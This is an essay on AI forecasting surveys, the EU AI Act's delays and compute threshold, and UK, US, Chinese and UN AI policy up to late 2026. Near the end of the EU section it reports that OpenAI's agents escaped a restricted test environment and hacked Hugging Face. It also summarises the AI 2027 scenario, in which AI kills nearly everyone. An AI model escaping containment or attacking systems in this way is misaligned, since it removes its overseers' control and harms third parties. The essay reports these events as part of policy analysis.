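In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

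The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute reported no date for the public.

News reports often leave out this condition. For a forecaster with these numbers, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is closer to 2057 than to 2050.

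The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, and the public expected AI to be less important.

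| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts most over these nine months, while the public barely changed theirs. The overall shift was modest, since 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

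Levels 9 and 10 roughly correspond to transformative AI, so experts gave it about a 35% chance by 2040. Their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% of 25%). The comparison is loose because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

### A question about three scenarios

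One of the panel's 2025 questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked which scenario would fit best. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the question because even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected AI to stall had no matching option, and calling so much progress "slow" may have raised respondents' expectations.

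A researcher at the institute replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The researcher's reply answers the complaint that there was no option for slower progress, but not the worry that the scenario descriptions influenced respondents.

The post also raised a second problem, and the institute accepted it. Respondents had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. If a respondent expects a share *s*ⱼ of the panel to choose "rapid" in each possible future *j*, which has probability *p*ⱼ, the expected share is

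$$\sum_j p_j s_j.$$

This equals the probability of rapid progress if the panel will be unanimous whatever happens. But a respondent who is certain that progress will be moderate, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, should answer 23% even though they see no chance of rapid progress. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* quotes the new wording.

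### AI 2027 and Metaculus

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the following few years. In it, an AI company automates coding in March 2027. Its systems then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at everything, arrives by the end of that year. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

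The authors regarded 2027 as a plausible year, not as their median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 at publication, and some co-authors expected a later date. The blogger titotal soon criticised the model behind the forecast. One version assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *d* months, infinitely many doublings take

$$d(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots)=10d$$

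months. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at a minute or a day. Anyone who adopts such a curve has assumed most of the conclusion.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own scenario and found that most of its qualitative predictions were on track, but measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark by mid-2025, but no system had reached that by the end of the year. If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, automated coding would arrive in early 2028 and superintelligence in the first half of 2029, but one year of grading can't test the part of the scenario in which AI speeds up its own development.

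A new version of the model in December 2025 moved the dates later, putting automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, the Guardian reported. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, moved them earlier again. Some people at AI companies still expect something close to the original story. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, personally forecasts "broadly superhuman AI" by about the end of 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*.

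Metaculus forecasts have also moved both earlier and later. In 2020 the median date for the "first general AI system" was about fifty years away. By December 2024 it was 2031, according to a 2025 review of forecasts by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In July 2026 it was October 2032, and the median for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. Some medians moved later during 2026 even as benchmark scores rose quickly.

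The exact rules may explain part of this. The general system must be able to assemble a complicated model car, so better language models alone aren't enough. The weaker system must play an old video game and pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. A date can slip because nobody has run the test.

### What the public expects

In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public predicted less progress than experts did in 71% of forecasts, according to Portfolio. The public's median forecast was that generative AI would assist 10% of American working hours in 2030, compared with 18% for experts.

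Other surveys suggest that the public expects human-level AI sooner than experts do. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would be better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other nonhuman minds, the median American adult expected human-level AI in about five years. AI researchers surveyed that year gave 2047 as their date for AI that could do all tasks.

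I don't think these results conflict as much as they seem to.

The panel asks about precisely defined quantities and usually provides a current figure, which gives people a reason to keep their forecasts close to it. "Human-level AI" is more open to interpretation. A fifth of the Sentience Institute's respondents believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and someone who thinks a chatbot is sentient may expect human-level AI soon.

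Loose wording can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Dafoe gave a fairly exact definition. But they asked for percentages, and Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people often say 50% when they mean they have no idea. The median of 54% may partly reflect this.

The samples also differ. The panel's public group is mostly people who had been especially engaged in earlier forecasting research, reweighted to resemble the country. They have probably had more practice with such questions than the survey respondents in the other two studies. Asking the same people both kinds of question would show how much of the gap comes from wording.

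The public tends to expect less from AI than experts do, but more harm to employment. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of AI experts.

People expect less of AI when they consider their own work. Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Anthropic in August 2026, and Anthropic asked 1,334 of its own staff similar questions. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of US workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work. Yet 39% of the adults surveyed expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

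Those answers can be consistent, since a machine that discovers a drug can't necessarily fix a boiler. Some people may also understand the obstacles to automating their own job better than the obstacles to automating laboratory work. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but they work mostly with software, where AI is strongest, and their employer profits from high expectations. Even they don't assume that automating tasks will reduce jobs in the short run, as 95% of them expected the company to employ more people within a year.

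Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that the link is about equally strong among US workers and Anthropic staff. The two groups seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what the effects would be.

### When an earlier date reveals an earlier mistake

The survey can't establish that the 2042 date is better founded than the 2061 date, so the change doesn't show that researchers had underestimated AI. In 1965, Simon's colleagues could have moved their predicted dates earlier and been further from the truth.

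Even a justified revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was careless. Suppose that in 2022 a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that current methods lead all the way to human-level AI. If they do, it has an 80% chance of arriving by 2047, and otherwise a 20% chance. The overall chance by 2047 is

$$0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=0.38.$$

ChatGPT then leads the researcher to raise the 30% to 50%. This brings the chance of human-level AI by 2047 to 50%, so the median forecast moves from a later year to 2047. Both forecasts could be reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

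A long run of revisions in the same direction would be more suspicious, because forecasters who expect to move their date earlier next year should move it now. AI Impacts has recorded three revisions, all towards earlier dates, but the first moved the date by only a year or two, and each survey had different respondents. That's much weaker evidence than the IEA's record on solar power, where new installations exceeded the previous projection every year.

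There are no outcomes yet against which to check forecasts of human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Larger surveys can't fix this, because 2,778 people predicting one event still provide only one test. The Cybernews poll suggests that people may not even agree on when the event has happened. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. If that year ends without it, the result of this first test will be consistent with both the survey's forecast and a forecast of 1%.

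## The EU AI Act: a law overtaken while it was being written

Lawmakers have had to write rules for AI before anyone can check forecasts of human-level AI. The European Union's AI Act was the first broad AI law, and critics often cite it as a case of technology moving faster than government. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal had no rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added a chapter on such models during the negotiations. In 2026 they postponed a different part of the law, which had been in the original proposal, and the speed of AI progress doesn't explain that delay very well.

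### The timeline

The Commission drafts EU laws, but the elected Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, both have to agree to them.

| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament votes for duties on model developers | 26 |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text | 32 |
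| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for model developers begin | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as lifts | 87 |

The last two dates were originally in August 2026 and August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by sixteen and twelve months respectively.

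### A law sorted by use

The 2021 proposal resembled product-safety law. It sorted AI systems by intended purpose, the use that the provider describes in its instructions and advertising. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict duties on a list of high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. Chatbot providers had to make sure people were told they were talking to a machine. Most other software had no new duties.

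This works for a program that sorts job applications. Its maker knows what it is for and can test whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. The developer of a large language model has no single use to test for, because one customer may use the model to sort applications and another to write poems. If the law classified the model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, the developer would have to test it for every use on the list. If the law classified it as low-risk because the developer had no such use in mind, a recruitment firm would be responsible for a model that it could neither inspect nor retrain.

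The Commission could have known about general-purpose systems when it proposed the Act. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could already do many different tasks, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. In November 2021 the Slovenian government, which was then chairing the Council's negotiations, added an article on general-purpose systems, mainly to exempt them. OpenAI argued for a similar result. Time magazine reported that in 2022 the company told EU officials, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system".

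The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. It wanted some duties for high-risk systems to cover general-purpose systems that customers could use for high-risk purposes, and it left the details to the Commission for later. Lawmakers had therefore seen the gap before ChatGPT, but it had not seemed urgent.

After ChatGPT's release, Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and asked for codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. The December compromise set two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" also have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models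 against theft, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) explains.

### Ten to the power of 25

The negotiators chose to identify systemic risk by the amount of computation used to train a model, because they needed a measure that didn't depend on how the model was used. Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though a developer can try to rebut this. Developers can estimate the number before training begins, and in 2023 the threshold covered roughly the right models. The Commission said that year that these included GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

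A common approximation for the number of operations is

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, used 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3, released that December, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks. The law thus presumed systemic risk for the weaker model and not for the stronger one, which was a third of the way to the threshold.

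Such cases should become more common. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites estimates that each year training compute grows four- to fivefold and algorithms become about three times as efficient. At those rates, between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and August 2026, the largest training runs would become 100 to 250 times bigger, and a developer could match a March 2023 model with about a fortieth of the compute. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations then would need about 2.4 × 10²³ now, not far above the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a rough test for whether something is a general-purpose model at all.

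Critics agree that the compute threshold is out of date, but it is less clear whether to raise or lower it. A single threshold cannot both single out the most advanced models and cover every model with a given dangerous ability. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as the largest models grow. But if the danger lies in what a model can do, such as helping someone make a virus, the threshold should fall, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability.

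CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, warned that the threshold may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. It also objected to the Act's assumption that AI passes from model developer to product maker to user, since many companies now combine several models in one product and train models on one another's output. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

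The Commission has at least studied alternatives. In October 2025, its research service released six outside studies on classifying models (European Commission, 2025). CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a further proposal to count how many people use a model. The Act's annex already lists reach among the criteria the Commission can use when it designates a model. Reach would catch a popular chatbot but miss a powerful model with few users, so it could only supplement the compute threshold.

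### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars call the law's general difficulty in keeping up with technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set it out in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He described two causes: many laws assume that technology stands still, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them are becoming slower to do so.

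The first cause explains the compute threshold well, because the threshold is a fixed number that reflects the frontier of 2023, and the frontier has since moved. It explains the original list of uses less well, since general-purpose models already existed when the Commission wrote the list. The second cause also explains little, because the EU was faster with the AI Act than with its data protection law. It took 63 months to go from proposing the Act to enforcing its rules for AI models, compared with 76 months from proposal to application for the data protection law.

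The Collingridge dilemma comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which argued that a technology is easy to control in its early stages, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", because industries and habits have formed around it.

The second half of the dilemma describes the 2023 negotiations surprisingly well. When the Commission published its proposal in 2021, no European company had much to lose from rules on language models. Three French researchers founded Mistral in April 2023, and by November the French government was resisting binding rules partly to protect it. Germany had a similar interest in its own developer, Aleph Alpha, though both companies still had hardly any customers.

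The first half fits less well. ChatGPT showed lawmakers that language models would be popular, not that they were harmful. Researchers had already described many of the likely harms, and OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 discussed bias and misuse in 2020. Lawmakers in 2021 were held back less by a lack of information than by the lack of a reason to prioritize the subject.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The Centre for Future Generations raises a similar concern about the Act. It says that the Act took over three years while AI sped up, and that it may also be premature, locking the EU into an approach that doesn't match how AI develops. Both criticisms can be true of a law that is hard to amend.

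### Nine doublings

METR's long-run estimate is that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every seven months. On that basis, the 63 months from proposal to enforcement powers allowed for

$$2^{63/7}=2^9=512,$$

so a system that could manage a one-minute task at the start would manage one of about eight and a half hours by the end. The true figure is probably higher, since METR's estimates for GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview are more than eight doublings apart, and the two models came out only a little over three years apart.

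Drafting took 39 of the 63 months, or about five and a half doublings. The other 24 months, after the Act came into force, covered about three and a half doublings, or an elevenfold increase. The model rules were already settled by then, and lawmakers had chosen to give developers a year to prepare, followed by a year in which the duties applied but the Commission couldn't fine anyone.

Negotiators agreed on the chapter on models comparatively quickly, a year after ChatGPT came out, but nobody could enforce it for almost 32 months after that. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the law won't fully cover GPT-4, the model lawmakers had most in mind, until more than four years after its release. The length of the delay was a political decision, which lawmakers made knowing that AI was changing quickly, though companies do need time to prepare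 and officials need time to hire people who understand the subject.

### Why the high-risk rules are late

The rules the Commission had planned since 2021 for hiring software, credit scoring and medical devices were delayed, while the rules for general-purpose models kept their dates. If the pace of AI were the only cause, the rules for the newest technology should have been delayed most.

The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust but leaves the details, such as what engineers should measure, to technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce these by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many member states also failed to name the authorities that were supposed to supervise the rules. In its May 2026 announcement of the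 deal, reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *AI Act*, Parliament said the postponement was meant to allow time for the missing standards and support measures.

A small company that has to prove its software is accurate enough, with no agreed way to measure accuracy, may spend a lot on lawyers and still get it wrong. But this is an administrative problem. Standards committees work by consensus, and they would have struggled to write standards for hiring software in two years even if AI had not advanced.

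Industry also wanted a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission said there would be no pause, but in November its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to sixteen months. Satariano and Kang, in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, describe a meeting of senior EU officials in September 2026 at which some talked about using AI for economic gain and others about its risks. They found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that shortages of staff and money had held back enforcement (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

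These causes are hard to separate, because missing standards gave companies a good argument for a delay they also wanted for other reasons. The way the dates were set suggests that missing standards weren't the only cause. The Commission had proposed to start the rules a few months after the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council turned those latest dates into fixed ones. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the start no longer depends on the standards. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but the rules will not start sooner if the standards arrive early.

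Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU delayed the rules without using the extra time to fix them. Someone who thinks the rules are too weak could make the same complaint about the delay.

The Omnibus is also evidence that the EU can legislate quickly, since it went from proposal to law in about eight months. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026 and its final position on 16 June, according to the European Parliament (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, at what Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls the very last minute, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

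The same law added a ban that the Commission hadn't proposed, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Parliament and the Council agreed that this new use of AI was harmful, and the ban was in force about a year after the Commission's proposal. Rewriting the model chapter would be much harder, since the ban is narrow and few people opposed it, but slow procedure can't be the main reason the EU hasn't attempted a rewrite.

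### Powers to adapt without a new law

The Act's defenders say it can keep up with the technology because its drafters expected parts of it to become outdated. The Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months (or six, if they ask for more time). It can add uses to the high-risk list the same way, but only within the broad areas the list already covers. It can also designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists, so a model like DeepSeek's need not escape the rules for long.

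Codes of practice are the other flexible part. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models in consultation with companies and others, and the EU published it in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. It also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, defends the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission can draw on a panel of sixty experts.

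This is a good defence of the law's design, but a weaker defence of what has happened so far. The Commission has had the power to change the threshold since August 2024, and in April 2026 it still hadn't said whether it would. The Omnibus reopened much of the Act, but none of the Omnibus's 47 explanatory recitals mentions the threshold. One argument for leaving the threshold alone is that companies planning large training runs want to know which rules will apply, and each change would reward some of them and penalise others. But if that is the reason, keeping an outdated threshold is a choice, and a faster legislature wouldn't correct it.

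The codes are the easiest part of the system to update, but also the least binding. Companies may decline to sign them and show compliance in another way. The Omnibus recitals describe the codes as having "limited legal effect", and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve them by a formal legal act.

### Enforcement at the end of 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Enforcement began with a small staff. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk's October newsletter puts the office's AI safety unit at about 40.

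The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, says supervision had been very cooperative until then. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports Virkkunen as saying that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about security and about twenty got questions about copyright and training data. The requests don't imply that anyone has broken the law, and the Commission had apparently not fined any model developer by early December.

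The hardest case so far concerns models that were not yet on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, because product-safety law traditionally applies only once a product reaches the market. This is again a problem with the law's categories, since companies were already testing models before release in 2021, but a model can now do damage during testing.

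The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market.

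Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said after the hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The AI Office is at least following the technology. In November it briefed the Act's advisory forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). But a European Commission information page describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". Other members of Parliament have proposed adding rules on who pays when AI causes harm. Punto Informatico notes that the Commission's broad reading of the Act, which covers models that escape from testing, could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies.

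## Government planning for advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

South Korea has a broad AI law that took effect in January 2026, and China has had rules for chatbots since 2023. Britain and the US federal government have passed nothing similar, but they have set up institutes to test AI models, collected voluntary promises from companies and started talks with other countries. Bill Gates complains in *Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates* (The Straits Times, 2026) that no government understands AI as deeply as it needs to. Many people agree with him but disagree about the cause, which matters because a government that lacks evidence needs different help from one that has decided to wait.

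### Britain's testing institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The institute tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, but no law requires companies to hand over their models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

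The institute has unusually good access to unreleased AI models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations that had been able to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Legislation has moved more slowly. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government it formed has not introduced a bill. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, said in answer to a question in Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the government declined to support a bill banning superintelligence but said it was "exploring" narrower measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt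 won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

Spending came more easily. On 12 October, after a summer of security incidents involving AI models, the UK government announced changes to legislation and incident response (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Twelve days later it promised the institute another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits to use their models in the biosecurity work (Eastern Eye, *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*). The government therefore relies on these companies both for access to their models and for help with its own projects. This gives ministers a reason to avoid disputes with them, though it need not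 affect any test results.

### Reversals in Washington

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

The US AI Safety Institute survived, but the administration has renamed it twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how staff and leadership changes have affected its work (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

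On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). In October he created a Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead.

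Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of its board should also meet by then to review compliance. These steps are useful if the companies take them, but each company hires its own auditor and faces no legal penalty for breaking a voluntary promise.

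### State laws, and the attempt to override them

American states have gone further than Congress. The table lists four of the best-known laws.

| State | What the law requires | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| California (2025) | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | January 2026 |
| Texas (2025) | Nobody may build AI intended for certain harms, such as encouraging suicide | January 2026 |
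| New York (2025) | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Colorado (2024) | Companies guard against discrimination by AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions | Planned for February and then June 2026, but replaced before it began |

The Trump administration has tried to stop state AI laws since Congress declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI rules. That December Trump signed an order that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and that cut some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, and that in July the Federal Trade Commission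 sought comments on a theory that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's. None of these measures is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, the state gave in before any court had ruled. In May 2026, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mostly on notices.

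The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

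### Talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Bessent didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)).

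Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This sounds broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's description is weak evidence of what the two governments have promised, and neither has explained how the other could verify that it is complying. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

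### A scientific panel at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its forty members, who come from all regions, published their first findings on 1 July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. They concluded that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. They also found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

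The panel's evidence is uneven. The panel shows convincingly that benchmark scores have risen quickly, but its claim that people are adopting AI at an unprecedented pace relies partly on ChatGPT's early user count, which is a poor measure of use. It cites both a relative decline of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI and Danish data showing almost no effect.

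The panel is allowed to describe the science but not to recommend policies. At the launch, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait" (UN News (2026)), which was his own advice rather than a finding of the panel. The panel plans a fuller report in 2027.

### What 350 foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts about AI between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Respondents used sliders from 0 to 100 to predict how concentrated advanced AI would be in 2035 and how well countries' rules would fit together.

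More than 80% of the experts expected fragmented rules. Only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts were keeping pace with AI. The experts split on how many actors would be able to build the most advanced systems, with 46% expecting two or three and 54% expecting dozens. Few chose the middle of the scale.

CFR recruited respondents from its own members and from partner institutes, and doesn't claim that they represent experts in general. Among those who gave details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or over. A younger sample might well have reversed the overall split, because 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expected a few actors to dominate, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. On a five-point scale, 73% of respondents rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five, but only 39% rated their technical knowledge of AI that highly.

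CFR's shorter summary overstates one result. It reports that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. In the full results, more than 70% thought an accident would make rules more coherent, and a similar share thought the same of a binding treaty. Respondents could believe an accident would have that effect without considering it the most likely trigger.

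The survey is good evidence that foreign policy experts think governments are late, but it can't show that the experts are right. It also did not ask them to choose between explanations.

### The evidence dilemma

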